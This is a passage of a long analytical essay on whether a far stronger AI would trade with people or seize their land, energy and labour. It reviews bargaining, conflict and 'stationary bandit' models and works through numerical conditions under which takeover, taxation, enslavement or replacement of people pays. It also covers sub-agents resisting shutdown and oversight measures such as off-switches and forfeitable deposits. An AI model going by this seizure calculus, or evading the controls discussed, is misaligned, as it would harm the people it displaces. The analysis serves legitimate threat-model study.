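But Salib and Goldstein also argue that early rights carry little risk because, if AI systems did something frightening, people would probably unite and override them. An AI that follows this argument has to allow for the possibility that people will withdraw its rights in a crisis, perhaps one that some other AI caused. The easier the rights are to withdraw, the less they reassure the AI. Early rights could still help by building a record of honoured contracts and by creating businesses that would lose money if the contracts ended.

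### When the AI is much stronger

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail against an AI that could defeat people while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from trading with them. They think such an AI would have to be extremely powerful, partly because they expect comparative advantage to keep human work worth buying.

With their numbers, greater military strength alone changes the result only slightly. Peace is worth 6000 in total, so an AI that could seize everything without damaging it would get 6000 instead of 5000, and the discount factor it needs to keep trading would rise from 0.9994 to 0.9995. A fall in the value of trade matters more. If each round were worth 0.3 to the AI instead of 3, it would need 16,667 undiscounted rounds to earn 5000, or a discount factor of at least 0.99994.

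Rights could also help an AI become this strong, since it could use its earnings to buy weapons or improve itself. Salib and Goldstein reply that, for systems of moderate power, conflict is practically certain without rights, so rights can at worst delay it. They concede that the delay could make the eventual conflict much worse for people. Their reply also depends on modeling the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. If people and AI systems might have kept the peace anyway, rights that make the AI stronger could make conflict more likely as well as more harmful.

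To limit the danger, Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on duties. An AI could lose property or the right to trade if it improved its own capabilities without human oversight or invested in weapons. The penalty would depend on how much the violation helped the AI escape control, even if it hadn't yet harmed anyone. They would also deny AIs the right to improve themselves, copy themselves unsupervised or have full privacy.

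They suggest that humans invest in defence. An off-switch that worked only some of the time would still make an attack riskier. So would a system that crippled advanced AI chip production after a takeover, which might harm an AI far more than it harmed people. These measures lower the chance or the value of a successful seizure, so they could help even if the legal rights did not.

### When a longer future favours war

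In the merged game, trade yields a gain every round while victory yields one only once, so patience makes trade more attractive. But a captured mine keeps producing ore, and a captured data centre keeps running programs. If victory also yields a gain every round, patience raises the value of victory too.

*Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) presents a model of conflict over time in which agents waste more when they value the future more, when resources can grow faster, when they start with more and when conflict is more effective. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) explains how war can be worthwhile even between well-informed rivals. If doing better today helps a side do better tomorrow, the rewards of victory compound. A settlement shares what is available now but gives up the chance of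 a permanent advantage.

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, use a simple model in which two equal rivals compete in every period for a prize Y, and each spends e on arms. They can divide the prize peacefully, but only by staying armed. If they fight, the war destroys an amount D of that period's prize and eliminates the loser. The winner then takes the whole prize in every later period and no longer needs arms.

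War therefore costs the two sides D once and saves them 2e in every later period. With p as the discount factor, or as the chance of another period, peace is better when

D ≥ 2e × p/(1 − p).

If Y is 100 and D and e are both 30, peace is better only when p is at most 1/3. At a higher p the two sides fight, because the arms they would need to keep the peace cost more than the war would destroy. This happens even though neither side is declining and either could pay the other any amount to avoid war.

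In an appendix, the rivals also choose how much to spend on arms. Because the winner takes every later prize, they spend more when the future matters more. If war destroys half of one period's prize, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles their spending. This strengthens the case for war in two ways, because peace requires more arms and the savings from no longer arming last longer. When war destroys 30 percent of the prize, the highest discount factor at which the rivals still settle is about 0.33 when m = 1 and 0.51 when arms are less decisive (m = 1/3).

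### The split-or-flip experiment

McBride and Skaperdas tested the simpler model on 72 people at the University of California, Los Angeles. The instructions used the neutral words "split" for settlement and "flip" for conflict. Each player in a pair chose once. If both chose to split, each received 20 points in every round, a 50-point share of the 100-point prize minus a 30-point fee. If either chose to flip, a random draw picked a winner, who received 40 points in that round while the loser lost 30. In any later round, the winner received 100 points and the loser nothing.

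| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from flipping | Choices to flip | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Dal Bó used the same three probabilities in the prisoner's dilemma, where a longer expected future made people more cooperative, but here it made them more likely to fight. The share of pairs that settled is much smaller than the share of choices to split because either player could start a conflict alone.

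Almost all of the effect came from raising the probability from 0 to 0.5. The difference between 63 and 66 percent was not statistically significant, although flipping paid far more at 0.75. About 65 percent of the players followed the predicted pattern across all three probabilities if ties are counted, and 54 percent did if they are not. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that risk aversion or a dislike of unequal results may explain why some of the others did not.

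The experiment shows that many people will accept the losses of a conflict now for a chance of lasting gain. They had little opportunity to do anything else, since the fee stood for a fixed level of arms and nobody could build trust or agree to disarm. A settlement also lasted for the whole match, so players couldn't change their minds after seeing how the other player behaved. McBride and Skaperdas themselves expect that rivals who value the future highly will have more reason to build courts and other institutions that could enforce disarmament.

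In *The Costs of Conflict* (2014), Smith and colleagues question another assumption, that a war destroys the same amount however heavily armed the rivals are. They argue that cooperation is more likely if destruction grows with arms. With the experiment's numbers, doubling each side's arms to 60 while destruction stays at 30 lowers the critical probability from 0.33 to 0.20. If destruction also doubles, the critical probability stays at 0.33.

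### Final victories and growing spoils

The two groups of models give different results partly because each leaves out something the other includes. Salib and Goldstein's merged game includes gains from trade but no cost of staying armed, while McBride and Skaperdas include that cost but no trade that the rivals would lose by fighting. Suppose the rivals in the experiment's example also gained a total of v per period from trading with each other. War would then end the trade as well as the need for arms.

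| Joint gain from trade per period | Highest discount factor at which peace is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.56 |
| 40 | 0.78 |
| 60 or more | No limit |

Arms cost the two sides 60 per period. If trade is worth at least that much, even very patient agents do no better by fighting, but if it is worth less, patient enough agents do. More patient agents lean towards whichever arrangement yields more per period once the fighting is over, so the same agent could be peaceful towards a valuable trading partner and aggressive towards a rival it must spend heavily to arm against.

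The result also depends on whether one victory ends the rivalry. In the case without trade, if a war eliminates the loser only half the time and otherwise leaves both sides as they were, the critical discount factor rises from 0.33 to 0.50. If the chance of elimination is one in ten, it rises to 0.83. A loser who survives may also retaliate or refuse to trade, which restores the punishment that the folk theorem relies on. Dispersed owners and AI systems with many hidden copies could therefore be safer from this kind of attack. But in earlier work, McBride and Skaperdas found that a longer future can still favour war when a side must lose several small conflicts before it drops out.

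Growth can favour seizure even when an agent doesn't discount the future at all. Suppose an agent can seize 5000 now or earn 3 per round from trade, and can reinvest everything it gets at a growth rate of g per round. If g is above about 0.06 percent, the reinvested income from trade never catches up with what the seized 5000 would have grown to. This is the same limit as before, because a resource that arrives later has less time to grow.

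If the gains from trade also grow at rate g, the agent catches up after 1,667 rounds, as in the original calculation. Stored zinc doesn't grow, so seizing it early brings no compounding gain unless the agent can put it to productive use. But computing power can earn money to buy more computing power, so later trade has to make up for a much larger gain from seizing early. An agent that can wait indefinitely may still seize computing power now, unless people left in control of their own economy would increase what they offer as fast as the agent could grow what it seized.

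## Why a much stronger agent might leave others productive

So far, the weaker side has had some chance of winning, or could at least make the stronger agent lose substantial resources in the fight. Suppose it can do neither. The probability p of a successful seizure is then 1, and the stronger agent loses almost nothing by fighting. Its choice depends only on whether it ends up with more by taking everything or by leaving the owners something to work with.

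### An economy run on strength

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) describes an economy with no property rights. People are ranked by strength, the ranking is fixed and publicly known, and anyone can take whatever a weaker person holds without using up any resources. Each person can consume only a limited amount. A jungle equilibrium is a division of the goods in which nobody wants to take anything from a weaker person or from the unclaimed goods.

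Suppose three people have three houses to choose from, one on a hill, one by a river and one in a wood, and each person can live in only one. The strongest likes the hill best and moves in there. The next strongest also prefers the hill but settles for the river, and the weakest gets the wood. Nobody fights, because everyone knows who would win. The result is efficient, in the sense that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Piccione and Rubinstein prove this for a wide class of such economies. If the three had bought the houses with gold, and the strongest had the most gold, they would have ended up in the same houses.

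In this economy, the weak keep something only because there is a limit to how much the strong can consume. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without such limits the strongest person would take everything, and they defend the limits as physical facts about people. But Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) describes autocrats' costliest appetites as those for military power, prestige and larger domains, which have no such limits. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has no natural limit either.

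Trade can also follow coercion. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, Houba and Luttens (2025) let a stronger agent impose a division of goods, up to some limit, after which the two agents can trade. In their example there are 4 units each of two goods, and the stronger agent prefers a balance of both. If it expected no favourable trade afterwards, it would take 2 units of one good and about 2.7 of the other. If it can also dictate the terms of trade, it takes 1 unit of the first good and all 4 of the second. It values this bundle less, but the weaker agent now has none of the second good and will give up much of the first to get some back. After trading, the stronger agent has 3.25 units of each good and the weaker one has 0.75.

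The weaker agent is no better off after this exchange than before it, because the stronger one dictates the terms. If the weaker agent had some bargaining power, both would gain and the exchange would count as trade, but the earlier seizure would still have weakened its position. We therefore learn little about how a powerful agent's partners came to accept the price by observing that it buys what it needs.

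### An AI that could not control its own enforcers

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) adds a paperclip-making AI to the jungle. It begins as the weakest agent but can use resources to become stronger. It can rob the weakest people first and use the proceeds to overpower stronger ones. If every increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the AI carries on until it has everything. Today's methods of making paperclips use only certain metals, but Gans points out that the AI could also invest in ways of making them from other materials, which would give it a reason to seize those too.

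The argument then depends on how an AI becomes stronger. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other, more specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires one whose goal is to accumulate power. Such a sub-agent would be stronger than the AI that made it, would have a different goal, and could use its maker's resources. The paperclip AI would then face the same problem as people who build a powerful AI they can't control. It foresees that it would lose its resources and make no paperclips, so it never switches the sub-agent on. It can still build research AIs, because they have no power to take anything from it. Since it stays too weak to steal, it has to get its resources through voluntary trade.

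This result holds only if the AI is quite sure that its sub-agent would betray it. In the earlier example, trade gives an agent 40 units, a successful seizure gives 100 and a failed one gives nothing. Suppose a sub-agent would certainly seize everything but might keep it. With linear utility, the AI would build the sub-agent if it thought its chance of receiving the proceeds was above 40 percent. Gans proves the result for the case where that chance is zero.

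Gans doubts that an AI could design a sub-agent that stops once it has done its job. A sub-agent that is never certain it has enough power has reason to keep accumulating it, and to avoid being switched off in case its maker needs it again. More seriously, an AI might improve itself while keeping its original goal, and so need no sub-agent. Gans leaves open whether this is possible and accepts that the danger returns if it is. Copying raises a similar problem, because a copy that has the same paperclip goal has no reason to rob the original, and many copies acting together could be far stronger than one.

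Even if the reasoning holds for the paperclip AI, it only makes one route to overwhelming strength less likely. A government or company could still build a power-seeking AI on purpose. Thompson starts at a later stage, where an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any person, can control any sub-agents it needs.

### Punishment and escape

Thompson considers four cases, each with less protection for people than the last. In the first, people still have a government that can punish theft. The ASI chooses whether to buy zinc or steal it, and if it steals, people choose whether to punish it. The best outcome for the ASI is unpunished theft, followed by trade, then punished theft. The punishment might be a fine, a cap on electricity or computing power, the loss of internet access, or the loss of a deposit the ASI put up as a guarantee of good behaviour.

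The ASI trades only if it believes that people would punish theft. Suppose people would lose 10 from a theft. If they would lose 6 by punishing it, they will punish, so the ASI buys its zinc. If they would lose 12, they will let the theft go, so the ASI steals. Thompson accepts that people might reasonably tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime. But an ASI that understood this could steal in small amounts. If people lost 5 from each theft and would lose 6 by punishing it, they would ignore every theft, even if they lost 500 over a hundred thefts. A deposit that the ASI loses automatically would help, because people would then lose little by punishing it.

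Now suppose that no government can punish the ASI, but other ASIs of equal strength control neighbouring areas. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. This idea comes from Charles Tiebout, who argued in 1956 that residents can discipline local governments by moving between them. The ASI can steal everything, which brings in S now but only a smaller amount s in each later period, because people leave for good. Or it can skim, which brings in a moderate amount T every period and gives people no reason to leave. With a discount factor of d, skimming is at least as good as stealing when

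d × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2. The ASI skims if d is at least 0.5, a lenient requirement. If people could move less of their production, so that the ASI still got 5 a period after they left, d would have to be at least 0.8. How much protection people get from being able to leave therefore depends on what the ASI wants, since miners can take their machinery with them but not a seam of zinc. It also depends on the ASI's rivals, because people gain nothing by moving if the rivals agree to take everything from newcomers.

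Trade is never the ASI's best choice in this case, because Thompson assumes that buying zinc is worth less to it than stealing, even after people have left and it can steal less. Competition between ASIs therefore limits how much they take from people but doesn't lead them to pay.

### The bandit who stays

In the third case, people have nowhere else to go because one ASI rules everyone or several act together. Thompson draws on Olson, who wanted to explain why many people in 1920s China preferred the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang to bandits who robbed them and left. Feng taxed people heavily and continuously, but he also used his army to suppress bandits.

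Olson distinguishes roving bandits from stationary ones. A roving bandit takes everything, since whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People then have little reason to produce, and there is soon little to steal. A stationary bandit keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share. Because his income rises and falls with his subjects' output, he has what Olson calls an encompassing interest in how much they produce. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson 1998) likewise argues that a bandit leader who can hold a territory gains by limiting his theft there and providing order and other public goods.

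A ruler who limits how much he takes can still leave his subjects very poor. Suppose a population would produce 100 units if nobody took anything, and produces one unit less for each percentage point of a levy. The ruler gets 16 units from a 20 percent levy, 25 from a 50 percent levy and 16 from an 80 percent levy. He chooses 50 percent, which cuts output to 50 units and leaves his subjects with 25 instead of 100. Because he gets half of any added output, he pays for public works only if they add at least two units for each unit they cost, so he doesn't build a road that costs 10 units and adds 15.

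A ruler with a larger stake in the same economy takes less. Olson makes this point about democratic majorities, which earn wages and profits as well as collecting taxes. An AI that owned businesses would be in a similar position. If it received a third of all income after the levy, the levy that maximized its total income in this example would be 25 percent. Output would rise to 75 units, split evenly between the AI and everyone else, who would keep 37.5 units instead of 25. Letting an AI own a share of the human economy could therefore lead it to take less if it ruled, although ownership might also help it gain that power.

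In this case, Thompson replaces skimming with a tax. The condition is still that d × (S − s) is at least S − T, but s is now what the ASI can take from people who have lost everything once and no longer try to produce much. Thompson expects an ASI to meet this condition and tax people because, as Hall also argued, a machine with no fixed lifespan has a long future at stake.

But how long a ruler expects to stay in power matters more than how long he lives. Olson shows that an autocrat with a short horizon gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the taxes it will yield while he rules. If a mine is worth 100 and yields 8 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last ten years takes the mine. An autocrat who expects no future in power behaves like a roving bandit. An ASI might expect a newer system to displace it. If its discount factor would otherwise be 0.9 and it sees a 20 percent risk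 of losing power each period, its effective discount factor is 0.72. That is high enough to sustain restraint if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.8.

Thompson suggests that an ASI might limit its own power, for example with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, so that people would invest more. Olson doubted such promises from human autocrats because no judge can overrule an absolute ruler. He found no long line of absolute rulers who had always respected their subjects' property. People who could inspect an ASI's code might have more reason to trust it, but only if they could tell that it wouldn't later replace that code.

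Another objection is that real rulers may not try to maximise revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) finds Olson's approach not fully convincing because it treats the ruler much like a profit-maximising firm, and mentions Stalin and Mao as real stationary bandits. A machine built to maximise something may fit that assumption better than they did. It would still protect its subjects only if their output served its goal better than anything else it could do with them.

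An ASI that enslaved people would also fit this case, as Thompson acknowledges. It would have reason to provide food, medical care and education where these raised output, and to avoid cruelty that lowered it. The argument predicts that people would survive and work, but not that they would be free or well off.

In the terms used here, a levy is still seizure rather than trade, since people would keep all their output if they could refuse. The ASI takes it in instalments small enough for production to continue. Thompson's ASI never buys anything in this case, because taxing always brings in more.

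### Selling what does not exist yet

In the last case, the ASI has only one encounter with people and no lasting claim on what they produce. Thompson takes the solution from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland to get ivory, rubber and beeswax for export. They controlled the supply of guns and could leave quickly after a raid, while the villages could not move or match their weapons. Villages could not protect themselves by refusing to deal with a violent caravan, because it could come back and rob them again.

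The villagers kept little in store and asked to be paid in advance. A caravan could steal stored ivory, but it couldn't steal ivory from elephants that nobody had hunted yet. It handed over goods such as cloth, alcohol and tobacco, which people used up before it could take them back, and then waited months or even years for the ivory. In the meantime, it had reason to keep its debtors alive and protect them from other caravans.

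In Leeson's model, a caravan can stay at home, raid the village or trade on credit. Suppose staying at home is worth 40, trade is worth 60 on delivery, and raiding a village with empty stores is worth less than 40. The caravan trades if its discount factor for the wait is above 40/60, or about 0.67, and otherwise stays at home. The villagers repay because the caravan would take what little they had if they didn't.

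This works less well if the wealth is hard to hide. If a village has cattle and a raid is worth 50, a caravan trades only if its discount factor is above 50/60, about 0.83, and less patient caravans attack. Leeson argues that such villages protected themselves partly by charging tribute for permission to trade. A caravan with a discount factor of 0.9 values trade at 54, so it would pay up to 4 in tribute to trade instead of raiding. Payments from patient caravans helped cover losses to impatient ones. If a raid is worth 60 or more, no caravan trades, however patient.

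Slaves were also hard to put out of reach, and the history of credit is consistent with this difference. Leeson finds that accounts from the first half of the nineteenth century rarely mention credit. It became common after the abolition of the Angolan slave trade in 1836 and of slavery in 1858, when ivory, rubber and wax grew more important. Exports from the remote interior through Angola reached nearly $4 million a year by the end of the century, so the threat of robbery hadn't stopped trade. But the evidence comes mostly from about 20 European travellers, and hunters and gatherers might have needed advances even if nobody had threatened them.

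In Thompson's version, people first choose whether to produce a surplus or only what they need to survive. If they produce a surplus, the ASI takes it. If they don't, robbing them isn't worth its time, so it either ignores them or pays in advance for future output. It pays if d is at least I/E, where I is what it gets from ignoring people and E is what the zinc is worth to it on delivery. If it is less patient than that, people live at subsistence.

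In the model, people get their highest payoff from trade on credit and take a loss under a levy, although Thompson describes them as worse off with the trade. They do better against a one-time visitor because they can refuse to produce. Under the permanent ruler, they have no choices in the model. If they could withhold their output from the ruler too, they might bargain the levy down or even get paid.

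Producers may not be able to protect themselves from a much stronger agent by keeping their stores empty. Olson argues that large populations rarely manage to act together, because each person bears the full burden of contributing but gets only a tiny share of the benefit. A village with a headman can therefore keep its stores empty more easily than millions of separate producers can. An overwhelmingly strong agent could also force people to work. For example, credit offered little protection against caravans that wanted slaves.

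The two cases also depend on different guesses about how little people would produce. Under the permanent ruler, Thompson assumes that robbing discouraged people is still worth more to the ASI than trading with them. In the one-time encounter, robbing people who produce only enough to live on is worth less than ignoring them. Trade on credit therefore requires people to leave much less for an attacker to take than they do after repeated theft.

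### When the agent can replace the producers

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, in which the ASI takes everything, requires three conditions at once: people can't impose credible sanctions, they can't leave, and the ASI is short-sighted. This follows from the model's payoffs, which assume that after the ASI has taken everything, its income in later periods is always lower than what a levy would have brought in.

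Suppose people produce 1 unit per period. The agent can seize everything, which yields 1 unit now and nothing later, or take a 50 percent levy, which yields 0.5 units every period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the levy is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 units, five times as much as seizing everything.

Now suppose that after the seizure the agent can put its own machines in people's place, and that these yield r per period from the next period on, net of their costs. Seizure is then worth

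1 + 0.9r/(1 − 0.9) = 1 + 9r,

which is more than 5 if r is above 4/9, or about 0.44. The machines don't have to be as productive as the people. They can be less than half as productive, because the agent gets everything they make and only half of what people make.

| Discount factor | Value of the levy | Seizure wins if the agent's own output exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | 0.29 |
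| 0.9 | 5 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.49 |

Patience raises this replacement threshold, but never above 0.5, the amount of the levy. Once the agent can get more than that by itself, no amount of patience protects anyone. In Thompson's condition, this is the case where s is larger than T, so d × (S − s) is always smaller than S − T. People's threat to leave also fails, because the agent can do without them. Effective sanctions would still deter theft, because they penalize it whatever the agent does with the land afterwards.

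A ruler that takes a smaller share of its subjects' output also has more reason to replace them, because their continued work is worth less to it. With output still at 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a 20 percent levy is worth 2, and seizure is worth more once the replacements' productivity, r, exceeds about 0.11. An 80 percent levy is worth 8 and raises the threshold to about 0.78.

A delay before the machines start producing helps people for a while. If the machines produced nothing until five periods after the seizure, r would have to exceed 0.68 for the agent to gain by seizing. With a delay of ten periods, r would have to exceed 1.15, meaning the machines would have to produce more than people do. But the agent could collect the levy while building the machines and seize everything once they were ready, which would return the threshold to 0.44.

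The main objection to all these models is that they assume the strong want what the weak produce. People also occupy land, use energy and are made of matter, and an agent might want the land, energy or matter instead. Olson compared the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. But a rancher gets rid of the herd if the land would earn more under wheat. If machines would produce 3 units on farmland where farmers produce 1, the agent gains by taking the land, however reliably the farmers pay. For the same reason, keeping stores empty doesn't protect a village if the raiders want its land.

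Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage, arguing that an ASI may leave zinc mining to people and save its computing power for harder problems. For this to work, human labour would have to be worth more than the food, space and energy that people use, and comparative advantage alone doesn't establish that. An agent could also treat places differently, clearing people from the sites where its machines would do well and taxing people elsewhere, so it might crowd them out gradually instead of seizing everything at once.

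Thompson also considers a self-sufficient ASI that doesn't want anything people own but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. Following the economist Ronald Coase, Thompson suggests that people could pay it to do less harm, and would be willing to pay more to prevent greater harm. But people can't pay an agent that wants nothing they have. If it does want something they have, and is strong enough to take it, the payment has to be something it can't get by force, such as work that people haven't done yet.

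Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that such an agent might prefer to leave Earth, because machines don't need air, water or mild temperatures and could build an independent industry in space, perhaps starting on Mars. For decades they would still need precision parts and equipment from Earth. Attacking people early would cut off those supplies, while cooperating would bring the machines closer to a point where people could no longer shut them down.

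This gives an AI a reason to keep people productive while it depends on their factories. Potapov describes the argument as qualitative and doesn't claim that independence would make an AI benevolent. Once the machines could make their own parts, their safety and supplies would no longer depend on good relations with people. Earth would then be safe from seizure only if it weren't worth the effort of coming back for it, and plentiful resources elsewhere don't establish that.

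## What the weaker side can still sell

An agent strong enough to take everything that already exists would still have to get future work from people by paying or forcing them. Whether it would pay depends partly on what the work is worth and partly on what the agent could do with the land, energy and materials that people use. Comparative advantage, Hall's main reason for expecting AIs to trade with people, only partly answers whether the agent would pay.

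### How both sides gain from trade

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* explains comparative advantage with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours worked without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Hours worked with trade | 25 | 45 |

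Freedonia is faster at making both goods, but it gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. Sylvania therefore has a comparative advantage in hot dogs. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog leaves both countries better off. At a price of 2, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's 45 hot dogs. Trading saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five.

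As in Hall's example, these savings are relative to having no trade at all. David Ricardo, the economist who made comparative advantage famous, likewise started from what England and Portugal could each do alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that this starting point assumes each side owns itself and can refuse to deal. Comparative advantage identifies who should do which job, but it doesn't determine who gets paid. A dictator who conquered Portugal would still want to divide the work efficiently between the two countries, but how the Portuguese fared would depend on what the dictator wanted.

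### When the alternative is seizure

Suppose trade with a group of people gives a stronger agent a surplus of 5, counting all future trade. The group's resources are worth 100 to the agent, and taking them would use up 20. The agent would gain 80 by seizing the resources and only 5 by trading, so it seizes them. Trade is better for the agent only if seizure would use up more than 95. Even if the surplus from trade doubled to 10, seizure would have to use up more than 90.

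*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which the two options are this unequal. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person swaps a video for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person used to make one.

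In the essay's example, the person can make 100 videos in a day and the world ends after that day. The essay concludes that the AI would attack even with a one in 50,000 chance of winning, but this leaves out the trade it would lose if the attack failed. Buying 100 videos saves the AI 1,000 joules, and seizing the person's energy would bring it a million. If the AI would lose only the trade by failing, its break-even probability is about one in 1,000. If it would also lose a million joules, it would need slightly better than even odds. The million-joule loss accounts for almost all of that increase, because the AI would need even odds without any trade.

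Yudkowsky concludes that comparative advantage doesn't protect a weaker party if a stronger one can take what it wants. Europeans could gain by trading with Native Americans, but the land was sometimes worth more to them than the labour of the people living there. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* objects that Ricardo's theory doesn't cover such cases, because the weaker side can't choose to be left alone. This objection corrects how Yudkowsky worded his argument, but the weaker side is still in as much danger. The same essay adds that a conqueror may be able to take both the land and the labour.

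### What a compromise would leave

Some writers on AI expect compromise anyway, because fighting is costly and most goals don't require harming anyone. An AI that wants paperclips, for instance, could buy them openly rather than risk being shut down for theft. This is Fearon's bargaining argument applied to AI, and here too the deal may leave the weaker side with very little.

In the example above, the agent can get 80 by seizing. The group can match that by handing over resources worth 75 and continuing to trade, which gives the agent a surplus of 5. The group is left with resources worth 25, assuming these are enough for it to keep supplying the same goods. In general, the group can keep as much as seizure would cost the agent plus the trade surplus the agent would lose.

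| Cost of seizure | Agent's surplus from trade | Most the group can keep, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 100 |
| 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 30 | 32 |

If the group needs resources worth 30 to survive, no compromise can save it in the second and third rows. In the last row, it survives almost entirely because of what it can sell. Every unit of surplus lets the group keep another unit of resources, so trade is worth more to a weak group than the original comparison of 5 with 80 suggests.

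The argument from cost also depends on how each cost changes over time. If mosquitoes could agree to stop biting, people might find it cheaper to supply them with stored animal blood than to eradicate them, but they would have to keep supplying it forever, whereas eradication is a one-time cost. If feeding costs 1 a year and the discount factor is 0.95, its total discounted cost is 20, so eradication is cheaper once its cost falls below 20. Better technology might lower both costs, so we can't assume that compromise will stay cheaper.

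As people lose influence, they may become less of an obstacle, much as hunter-gatherers rarely stand in the way of anything a modern government wants. That would remove one motive for attacking them, but it wouldn't make their land less valuable. Stronger agents could still displace them to get it, just as builders clear forests without seeing the animals there as a threat.

### How long AIs might want to buy human work

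Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights depends on lasting trade, and they accept that selling resources isn't enough to sustain it. If an AI values a stock of metal more than its owners do, both can gain from a sale, but after that there is nothing left to exchange. They therefore argue that trade can keep the peace only if human labour stays valuable.

Each sale also leaves less for an AI to seize. If people could live without everything the AI wanted, and sold it all, the AI would have no reason left to trade with them or attack them. The danger comes mainly from things people can't live without, such as farmland and energy.

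Salib and Goldstein first argue that people may stay better than AIs at some tasks for longer than expected. Training data may be scarce for some kinds of work, and human hands, which have nerves, may suit delicate jobs better than robots. AIs trained on human writing might even come to prefer that people do certain things, though Salib and Goldstein call this speculative. They expect AIs to eventually become more efficient than people at everything, after which their case rests on comparative advantage.

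They illustrate it with Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Doing so would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays Betty, a slower accountant, $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI that wants to discover prime numbers might have people maintain its servers, to free its own capacity for the search. In exchange, it could give them something it can easily provide, such as the formula for a vaccine.

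Alice runs short of time, but an AI can copy itself, so it runs short of whatever the copies need, probably computer chips or energy. An AI short of chips could gain by hiring people, since they don't need AI chips to live. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of it would do better to maintain its own servers, take over the world's power supply and let people starve.

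Suppose that maintaining some servers for a day takes a robot 2 hours of processor time and 10 units of energy. A human worker needs no processor time, but the worker's food, housing and transport take 50 units of energy. The AI is better off hiring the worker if it values an hour of processor time at more than 20 units of energy. If an hour is worth 100 units, the robot uses the equivalent of 210 units, and the AI would give the worker up to that amount for the job. If an hour is worth 5 units, the robot uses the equivalent of only 20, and hiring the worker wastes energy.

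Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage doesn't run out as AIs become more capable, because better uses for their processors make it costlier to spend processor time on maintenance. In this example, that depends on which abilities improve, starting from a processor-hour worth 100 units of energy:

- If the AI gets ten times better at finding primes and a processor-hour becomes worth 1,000, the most it would pay the worker rises to 2,010.
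- If it also needs only a tenth of the processor time to run the robot, the limit returns to 210.
- If it improves only at running the robot, the limit falls to 30, which is less than the worker needs to live.

A very capable AI could also design servers that rarely need maintenance. If it were short of chips, it could build more. Suppose it would give up 100 units of energy for an hour of processor time, and a new chip supplies that hour for 5. It then gains by building chips until it runs short of land, energy or materials, which people need too. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might relieve an energy shortage by developing fusion power, after which chips would again be scarce. Chips and energy could each become more plentiful, and human work keeps its value only while the supply of chips is harder to expand than the supply of energy.

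An essay on the economics website Econlib draws the same contrast between time as the limit on human work and computing power as the limit on AI. This is a good reason to expect people to keep some jobs while computing power is scarce, but we can't infer from it how long the scarcity will last.

### Wages that people can live on

The 210 units in the example are also the most the AI would pay, and the actual wage could be far lower. If there are more willing workers than servers to maintain, the workers will undercut one another. Yudkowsky makes a related point about selling a cookie to the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. Arnault might value the cookie at more than $77 and still refuse, because he can buy one for less elsewhere. The price of human work can't rise above the cost of the cheapest substitute, including machines the buyer could build.

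Comparative advantage doesn't set a minimum for that price. Suppose new software lets Alice do her tax return in three minutes. Betty can then charge her at most $50 for the hour's work. Betty still has a comparative advantage in doing tax returns, but she can't live on the work if she needs $60 an hour to cover food and rent.

In the standard example, Freedonia and Sylvania each have a fixed supply of labour, whether or not anyone feeds the workers. Yudkowsky objects to this simplification because owners sent horses to glue factories when their work was no longer worth the hay. The horses could still pull carts, and if their upkeep had been free, owners would have had no more reason than before to give up that work. But horses needed hay, and the land that grew it could grow something else.

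*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) responds to the many readers who raised this comparison with horses against an earlier essay, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*. The earlier essay argues that people are unlikely to share the horses' fate because they are far from perfect substitutes for AIs. If one kind of worker can fully replace another, the cheaper one sets the wage, but if the two do different things well, having more of one can make the other more productive. A discussion of the essay calls the argument plausible and supported by history, but "not a mathematical deduction". The argument depends on how well AIs can do each job, which could change.

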